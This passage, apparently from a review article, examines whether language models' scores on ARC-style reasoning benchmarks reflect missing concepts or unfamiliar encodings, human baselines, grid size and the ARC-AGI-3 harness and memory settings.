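Whether a model succeeds can also depend on which label is paired with which colour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found this in a small neural network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to learn miniature languages from examples. In these languages, some invented words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs.

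The network should do equally well whichever word means red. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it on 100 random phrases with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 phrases right under all pairings and 25 wrong under all of them. For the other 24, its success depended on the pairing.

They examined one phrase in more detail. Its rule was the same each time, and it tested whether the network could use a colour word it had seen only on its own. The network was right 62% of the time when that word meant green, but only 16% of the time when it meant yellow. Showing the examples in random order raised these figures to 73% and 41%, which reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

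A network that had the concept of "three times" would have it for yellow as well as green, so this one seems to have learned something less general than the rule. Because the network is small and was trained only on such languages, we can infer little about GPT-5.2 from the size of the effect. But the result shows why one fixed set of symbols is a weak test. Part of the gap between digits and punctuation could come from an unlucky pairing, and several random pairings would be needed to find out.

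### Checking that the model understood the new format

A model can also fail in an unfamiliar format because it doesn't understand how the format works. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) checks for this in 11 tasks with changed conditions, such as arithmetic in another base, programming with a different way of numbering list items, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Separately from the main task, the model answers a simple question that tests whether it understands the new conditions.

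Wu and colleagues use 27 + 62 as their arithmetic example. In base 10, the answer is 89. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, nine is written as 10. Adding 7 and 2 gives nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 gives nine again, so the solver writes another 0 and carries 1, which gives 100.

A model that answers 89 may have ignored the instruction about base 9, or it may have understood the instruction but been unable to add in base 9. In the comprehension check, the model has to give the number that comes after a given one. After 8, the right answer in base 9 is 10, and a model still counting in base 10 will answer 9. If a model passes the check but fails the sum, it is less likely to have misunderstood the instruction.

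GPT-4's results show how this works. All figures are percentages, and GPT-4 reasoned step by step for the sums:

| Base | Comprehension check | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 24.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 14.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 8.9 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 9.1 | 88.7 |

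In base 9, GPT-4 passed 90% of the counting checks but solved only 39% of the two-digit sums, so it usually knew how to count in base 9 but couldn't add reliably. The results across bases also suggest that exposure matters, because GPT-4 added two-digit numbers better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but less common in computing.

The relative gap was wider for longer sums. In base 16, GPT-4 kept 75% of its base-10 score on two-digit sums but only 11% on four-digit sums. That resembles GPT-5.2's larger relative loss on ARC-AGI-2, although GPT-4 is a much older model and arithmetic is a different kind of task.

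Wu and colleagues interpret such gaps as evidence that the models had learned procedures tied to the usual conditions. They also found that models and task variants that scored higher under the usual conditions tended to score higher under the new ones, which suggests that some of the skill transfers. They note that the changed tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. Sums in base 9, for instance, have more digits on average.

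The check is much less informative when a model fails it. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 passed only 41% of the checks in base 11, so its score of 4% on the sums could partly reflect confusion about the base. Passing is also limited evidence, because the check is designed to be easier than the sums. A model can know what comes after 8 and still lose track of the carried 1 in a longer calculation.

A check for a grid of symbols might ask the model which symbol is in row 3, column 5, or ask it to copy the grid exactly. It could also ask for a copy with every & changed to ?, which would test writing as well as reading without requiring the model to discover a rule. If GPT-5.2 did all of this as reliably with symbols as with digits, reading or copying errors would be an unlikely cause of its lower ARC scores. Beger and colleagues report only accuracy for the symbol runs, so such errors remain a possible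 cause.

Unlike the symbol test, Wu and colleagues' changes, such as switching to base 9, alter the answer, so a model has to reason under the new conditions. The symbol test changes only how the puzzle and its answer are written, and a model may be able to translate everything back into the familiar form. Wu and colleagues warn that this kind of shortcut can make a model look more adaptable than it is.

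### Practice as a control

The most direct way to tell whether a model lacks a concept or is just unfamiliar with the format is to give it practice in the new format using other concepts, then test it again. To test "inside and outside", an experimenter could first give the model symbol puzzles about counting, copying and moving objects, either as training data or as solved examples in the prompt. If the practice puzzles were also about inside and outside, the model might learn the concept from them, so a higher score wouldn't show that it had the concept before.

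Extra puzzles may also make a model better at ARC in general, so a second copy of the model should get the same practice puzzles in digits. Let *U*₀ and *N*₀ be the scores in the usual and new encodings before practice. Let *U*₁ be the usual score after practice with digits, and *N*₁ the new score after practice with symbols. The share of the gap that practice closes is:

*R* = 1 − (*U*₁ − *N*₁) / (*U*₀ − *N*₀)

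GPT-5.2's gap on ARC-AGI-1 was about 14 points. If practice reduced it to 3 points, *R* would be about 79%, and most of the gap would have come from the unfamiliar format. If the gap stayed at 14 points, it would be more likely that the model really depends on the digits, though it might just need more practice.

The symbols should also change from one practice puzzle to the next. If & always stood for red, the model could learn new associations for & to replace the ones it had for 2. Practice would then close the gap by teaching the model the same shortcuts with new symbols.

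Neither Beger and colleagues nor Mirchandani and colleagues included this control in their symbol tests. Their models practised with the new symbols only in the puzzles' demonstrations. Lo and colleagues did train models on pictures, and those models then applied rules very accurately, but they had practised the same kinds of task that they faced in the test.

The addition experiment comes closer. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked sums into the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. By the formula above, the examples closed about 81% of the gap with base 10, and in base 8 they closed all of it. GPT-4 could evidently do most of what the task required with so few examples, and its first scores had greatly understated this ability.

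But those examples were addition problems in the same base as the test. GPT-4 may have become more familiar with the notation or learned from the examples how to carry in that base. Giving it subtraction examples in base 9 and then testing it on addition would better distinguish these explanations. The gains were also levelling off by 16 examples, and Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the remaining gap.

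Giving a model too few examples can make it perform worse. A single example lowered GPT-4's score from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues suspect this has to do with the letters these bases use as extra digits. An experimenter who stopped after one example would have concluded that examples lower the model's score.

Practice may also fail to carry over if the test grids differ too much from the practice grids. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small models on program-generated puzzles based on known ARC rules. When they changed the grid size but kept the rules, accuracy fell sharply. Larger grids are harder to read and write, so lower accuracy on them doesn't by itself mean that a model missed the rule. Practice in a new encoding would therefore have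 to include grids as large as those in the test.

The form of the answer also mattered. When Nishat and colleagues had the models write a program for the rule, they got some correct solutions that the models hadn't produced when writing the output grid directly. A practice experiment could ask for both kinds of answer, because a model that still fails to write grids in the new symbols may be able to express the rule as a program.

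## How do people compare, and would they do as well in the model's format?

On ConceptARC, o3 scored slightly higher with grids written as digits than people did with pictures, but nobody knows how well people would do with digits. Human scores are the main evidence that grid tasks are easy, but people had coloured grids, editing tools and instructions that models usually don't get.

### How researchers measure human performance

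*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of people on ARC-AGI-1 and covers all 800 public tasks. Its 1,729 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and made 15,744 attempts. About 11 people tried each task. Most participants received five random tasks, with no time limit and three attempts at each. After every attempt they learned only whether it was right.

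Participants saw coloured grids and built their answers in an editor. They could colour cells singly or in groups, fill a connected area with one click, and copy all or part of the test input. Before starting, they watched animated instructions, solved a practice task and passed a quiz, which they could retake as often as they liked. These are the percentages of tasks they solved:

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
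| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Two | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Three | 76.2 | 64.2 |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of participants solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing. A quarter of participants left before finishing. The three-attempt score would be 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues warn that different pay or a different sample of people could also change the averages.

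For 790 of the 800 tasks (98.8%), at least one person found the solution. This is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but it reflects the combined results of a group. If each of ten people had only a 30% chance of solving a task, at least one of them would solve it 97% of the time. A single run of a model should therefore be compared with the average person.

For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, with ten people assigned to each game. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt per game but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to wrap up each attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

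The Foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but that figure partly reflects how it chose them, because it kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants and lists results for the 25 public games. In those results, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players completed one game, while only 2 of 14 completed another.

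ARC Prize states that people and AI systems received identical information: the same opening prompt, the same list of actions and no mention of ARC. But information can be much easier to use in one form than another. People also played about nine games per session, so they could get used to the controls and the kinds of rules the designers favoured, whereas a model that starts each game afresh cannot.

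### Would people fail with rows of integers?

The puzzle that Wang and colleagues printed both as a picture and as lists of digits suggests that they would, but it is an illustration, not an experiment on people. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post, offers a similar guess, that clever programmers would probably solve such a puzzle with enough time but most people would not. One of the steps it suggests is to print the grids in a readable layout, which would turn the digits back into something like a picture.

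There seems to be no published experiment in which people solved ARC tasks from digits or any other text. Beger and colleagues also say this is untested, and acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts as models. When people produced correct grids on ConceptARC, they rarely gave rules based on such shortcuts, but they saw no numbers for the colours, so they couldn't have ordered the colours by number. Beger and colleagues say their objection to treating high scores as proof of humanlike abstraction holds whether or not people would use these shortcuts.

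The closest experiments used much smaller puzzles. For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu designed a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture-based intelligence test. The solver fills in the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of digits. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 did better than 40 undergraduates on these puzzles.

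Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to 301 people online and to two newer models. They also made versions with symbols instead of digits, and versions with the blank in a random position instead of the bottom right corner. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Solver | Digits | Symbols | Blank moved |
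| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

People can infer rules from digits, and unfamiliar symbols hardly affected their scores. The symbol version left out puzzles in which the digits count up or down, so the two averages cover slightly different puzzles. But these puzzles have only nine short entries, arranged in rows and columns, and most ARC tasks are far larger, so someone who can continue 2 3 4 may still be unable to find a shape among hundreds of digits.

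Both models scored about 33 points lower when the blank was moved, although GPT-4 correctly located it in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell asked. So understanding the format was not enough for GPT-4 to solve the puzzles in it. Both models date from 2023, and the prompt told them to give only the answer, so a current reasoning model might not have this problem.

People can also solve puzzles presented as text. Participants in *TextGames* (2025) played one- and two-dimensional text puzzles through a web page and easily reached full scores, especially at the easiest level. But people rely on familiar appearances. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), researchers redrew a game so that empty space looked like platforms and ladders. This hurt players' performance about as much as hiding what the objects were.

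Researchers testing people on ARC would have to specify what "the model's format" means for a person. People can look down a column if the digits are in a square block, but not if they are in a single unbroken string. A person with coloured pencils could also redraw either one as a coloured grid. People might do well with the block and badly with the string, which would support opposite conclusions about whether the comparison with models is fair.

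### Grid size as an indirect test

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, looked for evidence in existing scores. He argued that if larger grids are harder for models but not for people, the models' extra difficulty probably comes from handling the grids rather than from harder rules.

One analysis sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 struggled with tasks above 512 cells. o3 solved 366 of the 400 tasks and coped with up to about 4,096 cells. Human success rates from H-ARC did not vary with task size. o3 did better than the average person on small tasks and worse on the largest.

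Most tasks have about 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size can suddenly solve many more tasks. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's improvement.

LeGris and colleagues' analysis of output size mostly agrees with his. The correlation between output grid size and human success was −0.02 on the evaluation tasks and −0.16 on the training tasks. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in success between tasks.

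Bober-Irizar also enlarged tasks by doubling every row and column, which turns each cell into a 2 by 2 block. Of the 39 tasks that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved at normal size, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged. Luck can't explain a drop that large. The model had solved 57 tasks in an earlier test and solved 39 of them (68%) again when retested. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 in another test at normal size.

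This is strong evidence that grid size matters, but much weaker evidence that the model misread the grids, because the enlarged output also has four times as many cells to write. Suppose that all of o1-mini's failures to repeat a success came from random slips in writing single cells. With a 68% chance of writing a normal grid correctly, it would have a 0.68⁴, or about 21%, chance of writing the enlarged one correctly. That predicts about 8 successes out of 39, and Bober-Irizar found 8. The assumption is too simple to explain everything, and random slips in reading would give the same prediction because the inputs grew by the same factor. But the result can be explained without any misreading.

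Longer reasoning is another possible cause. If a model copies or compares parts of the grids while it works, larger grids give it more text to keep track of. Enlarging a grid can also change the puzzle, since "move one cell to the right" becomes "move two cells" and a thin diagonal line becomes a staircase of blocks. Bober-Irizar judged the two versions to be similar in difficulty, but he didn't test people on the enlarged ones.

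The H-ARC editor may be part of the reason task size hardly affected people, since a participant can fill a large area with one click, while a model needs up to 1,800 tokens to write a 30 by 30 grid. Bober-Irizar acknowledged that a model might fail either to understand a large task or to write out the answer, and he saw cases where o3's approach was right but its answer skipped a row. His experiment therefore can't fully support the claim about perception in his title.

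Large grids can be hard for models even when there is no rule to infer. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested models on finding words in grids of letters. A Claude model found three-letter words 95% of the time on the five smallest grid sizes and 2% of the time on the five largest. The largest grids were 100 by 100, far beyond ARC's limit, and larger grids also take longer to search.

A better test of Bober-Irizar's explanation would enlarge the inputs but ask for the output at its original size. If o1-mini then solved most of the 39 tasks, the main obstacle would have been writing the larger outputs. If it still failed, the obstacle would more likely be reading or reasoning over the larger grids.

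### Whose mistakes do models make?

Two solvers with the same score may fail for different reasons, so researchers also compare wrong answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*, made 16 simplified puzzles with one demonstration each. Eight used 3 by 3 grids, and eight used 5 by 5 grids with ideas from ConceptARC. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved them in colour on a tablet, while models received digits. After exclusions, the study had 144 people and 26 models for the smaller grids, and 88 people and 20 models for the larger ones. The average scores in percent were:

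| Solver | 3 by 3 puzzles | 5 by 5 puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 3–5 | 17.2 | Not reported |
| Ages 6–8 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Ages 9–11 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Ages 12 and over | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Language models | 33.2 | 11.9 |

Models and young children often made the same mistake of copying one of the grids they had been shown. Copying was the most common error up to the age of eight and became much rarer after that. Older participants more often had the right idea but made a slip, such as moving a cell too far or forgetting to change its colour. Models rarely made such slips and more often combined the grids cell by cell, for example by keeping every coloured cell from all three. Some models seem to have done arithmetic with the colour codes, subtracting teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2).

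Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models failed to grasp the underlying concepts. The encoding could explain part of the difference, though, because people who see only colours can't subtract one colour from another. The models' resemblance to children is also limited. Most were open-source models from 2023 or earlier, and the GPT models, among the best, rarely copied.

The pattern was reversed among adults in H-ARC. Copies made up 9.2% of people's wrong answers on the evaluation tasks, compared with 3.5% for a system built on GPT-4o and 1.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People had a copy button, which made a copied grid easy to submit after giving up. Children, adults and models can produce the same wrong grid for different reasons.

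### An unfamiliar alphabet for people and models

Letter-string puzzles allow a fairer comparison because people and models can receive the same text. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar material in training. When they shuffled the alphabet, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse.

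Here is one of the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet:

```
Letters 1–9:    xylkwbfzt
Letters 10–18:  njrqahvgm
Letters 19–26:  uopdicse

q a h v  →  q a h m
k w b f  →  ?
```

Only the last letter changes. In this alphabet v is 16th and m is 18th, so the rule is to move the last letter forward two places. The letter f is 7th and t is 9th, so the answer is k w b t. The ordinary alphabet doesn't give an answer, because m comes nine places before v and there are only five letters before f.

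Lewis and Mitchell gave 263 people 14 puzzles each, using alphabets with 0 to 20 letters out of order or with symbols in place of letters. Both the people and the models were shown the alphabet for each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger.

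People adapted less well when the puzzles were harder. Their average fell to 36% with one extra complication, such as a string in reverse order, and symbols lowered their accuracy substantially. People may therefore cope with an unfamiliar format only when the puzzle is easy. If the same is true of grids written as digits, they might solve simple ConceptARC tasks but fail at much of ARC-AGI-2.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting rather than analogy. Solving the puzzles requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, a task language models were known to do badly. To test this explanation, the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, which it typically used to look up positions. It then did about as well as the 196 people they tested, while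 GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. According to the published error counts, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two.

One group of mistakes fits their explanation well. On puzzles that extended a sequence by a two-place step, GPT-4 failed 9 times out of 10. It used code to measure the step only in the case it solved. In the other nine, it wrongly assumed that the step was one place.

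But GPT-4 could also reason at length before answering in the condition with code, while the prompt in the other condition told it to give only the answer. Webb and colleagues would have needed a third condition, with long reasoning but no code, to show that counting made the difference. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. A one-place puzzle needs little more counting than that, although it requires several such steps in a row.

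Lewis and Mitchell used those questions about neighbouring letters to check that the models understood the alphabet. For people, they report a solved example and attention checks, but no such questions. Webb and colleagues gave people an example in the ordinary alphabet and an attention check that involved picking a vegetable from a list. They read GPT-4's code and explanations, and found that every correct answer came with an accurate account of the rule. Neither study therefore shows how many of the people's mistakes came from misunderstanding the alphabet.

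Some wrong answers to the letter-string problems follow a valid rule that wasn't the intended one. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters works too. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. So when people and GPT-4 received the same text, unintended rules accounted for similar shares of their errors. This makes it more plausible that some of the difference on ConceptARC arose because people saw pictures. However, the ConceptARC comparison was about correct answers rather than types of error.

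GPT-4's success with code shows that it could infer many of these rules once it had the positions, so its earlier failures didn't prove that it couldn't reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell's result still matters for judging how a model copes with an unfamiliar format on its own, because the people solved the problems without code.

### What equal treatment would require

A fair comparison would give people and models the same encoding, instructions, practice, tools and number of attempts. Both groups should solve some tasks from digits and others from pictures, so that nobody sees the same puzzle twice. Researchers could then compare how much each group's performance drops when the format changes.

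Even when people and models are allowed the same number of attempts, those attempts are hard to compare. A second attempt raised people's score on the ARC evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%, a gain larger than many reported gaps between people and models. People also knew that their first answer was wrong, while a model scored on two independent runs doesn't get that feedback. LeGris and colleagues compared the two-attempt human score with 42% for the GPT-4o system, but that system had generated about 8,000 programs before choosing what to submit. People also try out ideas before they answer, but there is no way to count them.

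Tools most affect the last step, writing out the answer grid. A model could have commands for copying the test input, filling an area and changing single cells, much like those in the editor people use. It would need to write only the changes, so its score would depend less on reproducing hundreds of cells. Alternatively, people could type out every digit, as models do. If models can run Python, people should have a comparable way to count and measure.

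Small differences in presentation also matter. An earlier study reported that people answered 90% of a set of sentence-comprehension questions correctly. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated the test with 120 people. Those who could look back at the sentence scored 85.2%, and those who couldn't also scored below 90%. A person solving a grid task should therefore be able to see the demonstrations throughout, as a model can.

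Identical conditions could still favour one side. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the possibility that ARC may have become unfair to language models by leaving out language to be fair to people. People have spent their lives looking at objects, while language models have trained mostly on text, so the same ten practice puzzles would leave them with very different levels of skill in either format. It would be fairer to let both practise before the test until they can reliably copy a grid and name the contents of any cell.

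## What happened to ARC-AGI-3 scores when only the interface changed?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99% in another, without retraining. The setups differed in their harness, the software that sends each frame to the model, keeps or discards its memory, and passes its actions to the game. Someone who saw only the 13% score could easily have concluded that the model couldn't learn unfamiliar rules.

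### Games without instructions

Each frame shows the 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 25 games are public and 110 are private. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, called "semi-private", and keeps the other 55 for its competition. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

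The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level it completes:

*level score* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

Here *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. Unfinished levels score zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

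Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A model completes the first in 20 actions, the second in 40 and the third in 25, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, and the weights of all six levels add up to 21:

*game score* = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 21 = 16.3%

The model finished half the levels and matched the human action count on one of them, but scored only 16%. A low RHAE can mean that a model never understood the game, or that it understood but used more actions than it needed.

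Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, the highest of the frontier models that scored below 1% at release in March 2026. A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game can score up to 4.8% on that game, so these models seldom completed even the first level efficiently.

### The Foundation's case that format wasn't the limit

The official harness at launch sent each frame as text, gave the model no tools and told it little more than that it was playing a game and should win. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that neither perception nor this format held the models back. The Foundation had hired researchers to build better harnesses, showing them only three of the public games, and tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with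 or without the Duke harness. The Foundation concludes that models can solve such games through the existing format if someone supplies the right strategy, and that handcrafted strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

Opus 4.6 played TR87 almost perfectly, so the format didn't make success impossible. It may still have made the game harder, because a good harness can compensate for an awkward format, for example by storing what the model has worked out so that it needn't read everything again. Testing the effect of the format would require changing how the frames are presented while keeping the strategy the same, but the Foundation changed the harness and kept the format.

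BP35 is even less informative. Both scores were zero, and the model could have missed the concept, misread that particular game, or forgotten what it had learned. The Foundation describes the split between games as extreme across the public set, but two examples from one model can't support a general claim about perception.

Newer models later completed both games. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 pictures of the frames and let it look back at earlier ones, with the same tools for every game. It finished TR87 in 140 actions and BP35 in 521, compared with human baselines of 414 and 651. BP35 can evidently be completed without a strategy written for it, but the result doesn't show whether the newer model or the new harness made the difference.

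### Misunderstandings in the replays

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of conceptual failure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

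Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how to use it to solve the game. In the game cd82, Opus identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce the target. Models also confused the games with familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout.

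Sometimes a model completed a level despite misinterpreting the game's rules. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the incorrect assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

The cd82 example is good evidence against a perception error, since Opus described both effects correctly. But ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred. The GPT-5.5 traces also came from a separate mode that prompted the model to explain itself, because the model didn't return its reasoning in the official runs.

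### What the model could remember

OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's replays and blamed much of it on the harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest turns.

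A 64 by 64 grid takes about 4,100 characters, so the window holds roughly 42 frames. An action that sets off an animation can return several frames, and the harness passed on up to seven. If every action returned seven frames, the window would hold only the model's last six actions.

OpenAI switched to two settings it already uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, with the frames still given as text, Sol improved from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so the contribution of each is unknown. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

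Sol's official score was lower, at 7.8%, because it came from the semi-private games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues list both figures for the same model in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The settings roughly tripled the score on the same games. Part of the fivefold difference between 7.8% and 38.3% comes from switching to easier games.

The same mix-up affected the comparison with Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. Han and colleagues calculated from the published results that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the official harness, slightly higher than Sol.

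The Decoder reports that Chollet responded by accepting general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered that acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

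OpenAI's finding suggests that forgetting could explain why a model in the earlier replays failed to carry a lesson from one level to the next. By the time Opus finished the first level of ka59, after 37 actions, its earliest moves were close to dropping out of the window, or already gone if there had been animations. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for cd82, where the two discoveries were only two steps apart, and it doesn't explain why a model would see Breakout in the first place.

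### GPT-6 Astra with and without its own memory

The ARC Prize Foundation now reports scores from two harnesses. It defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface, shared by all providers, in which the model carries forward any notes it writes, and the Provider Adapter as one that uses the provider's own methods for managing context. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, those methods were preserving the model's private reasoning and compacting long conversations.

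ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The scores are percentages:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
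| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level. This gap is the best evidence that memory alone can determine the score, because the model and games were the same and the adapter, as described, adds no advice about how to play.

Extra reasoning effort barely helped Astra with the adapter. With the Standard harness, more effort generally helped, presumably because the model had to work out much of the game again on each turn. But it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

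Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for its best Standard run. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, but people in the human tests didn't lose their train of thought after each key press. A low Standard score may therefore reflect poor note-taking rather than an inability to learn the rules.

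Later models show the same pattern. Faisal reports these figures from the ARC Prize results of December 2026, except for Claude's second score, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

Claude's 97.7% is listed without a harness, but it presumably came from the adapter because it is so far above Claude's Standard result. The ranking also depends on the harness, with Claude ahead on Standard and GPT-6.2 Astra ahead with the adapter.

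### Pictures instead of text

Han and colleagues changed the encoding as well as the memory. They started from the official setup and modified it step by step, using GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort on the 25 public games:

| Setup, with each change added to the last | RHAE | What the change affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 | |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.32 | Encoding and room in memory |
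| More actions and time | 51.66 | Limits on play |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 | Memory |
| Two files for notes, with advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 | Memory and strategy |
| All past frames stored, with a tool to view and enlarge them | 94.10 | Memory and perception |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 | Perception |

The jump from 13.33 to 47.32 may not come from encoding alone, because the two scores also came from different setups. The first is the official score, obtained through OpenAI's API. Han and colleagues ran all the others through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they advise treating the official score as an external reference. Running the text version through Codex too would have made the comparison fair, but they report no such run.

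Pictures also use far fewer tokens than text. A text frame takes about 4,000 tokens, while a picture of it, enlarged to 512 by 512 pixels, takes about 308. A 175,000-token context therefore holds about 42 text frames or 568 pictures. Sol may have done worse with text because it had trouble understanding the format, or because the text pushed everything it had learned out of its context. Han and colleagues suspect that the saved space accounts for part of the gain from using pictures.

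A second experiment supports the memory explanation. When text grids went back into the finished harness, Sol scored about the same as with pictures and took only slightly more actions, though it used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. So Sol could play very well from text once it had good notes and could look up earlier frames. However, the rest of the harness stayed the same, so if the inspection tool still returned pictures, Sol wasn't working from text alone.

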